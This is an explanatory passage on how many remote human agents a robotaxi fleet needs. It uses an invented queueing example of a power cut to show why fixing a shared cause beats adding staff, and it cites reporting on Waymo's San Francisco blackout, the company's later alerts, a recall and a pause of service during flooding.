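A fallback that relies on people has limited capacity. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About one agent for every 43 cars can be plenty if the cars need help at different times.

In an invented example, a city has 800 robotaxis and 20 agents, and each request for help takes an agent one minute. If each car asks for help every two hours, about seven agents are busy on average. If the requests are independent, all 20 would be busy only about 1/44,000 of the time.

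Then a power cut makes each car send a request after every 10 minutes of driving. The cars would make 80 requests a minute if they never had to wait, but the agents can answer only 20. A waiting car can't make new requests, so the queue stops growing once each car gets one answer every 40 minutes (800 cars divided by 20 answers a minute). Each car then drives for 10 of those minutes and waits for 30.

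| Response to the power cut | Wait per request | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 minutes | 600 |
| Twice as many agents | 10 minutes | 400 |
| Half as many requests | 20 minutes | 400 |
| A tenth as many requests | 1 minute | 8 |

Doubling the staff still leaves half of the fleet stopped in the road. Dealing with the shared cause once for all the cars works much better because it removes most of the requests. None of the numbers in this calculation come from a benchmark. Benchmarks score each input separately, so they can't be used to predict how many alarms will arrive together.

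The model also assumes that the fallback keeps working. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo's own facilities also lost power. Stopped cars can also trap one another. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others and that staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

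Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. This works as a shift detector for the whole fleet. Detecting a shift is easier across a fleet than in one car, since hundreds of cars rarely meet dark signals in the same hour by chance. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo manager told city officials that cars there no longer need to contact an agent at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

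When cars request fewer confirmations, they make fewer needless stops, but people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop could be wrong. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 over problems at manually controlled junctions and closed freeway lanes. Those problems may be unrelated to the blackout update, but a remote agent might have caught errors of this kind.

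The same month, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars caused traffic jams on streets flooded by a storm, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). An instruction about dark traffic lights does not help a car deal with deep water.
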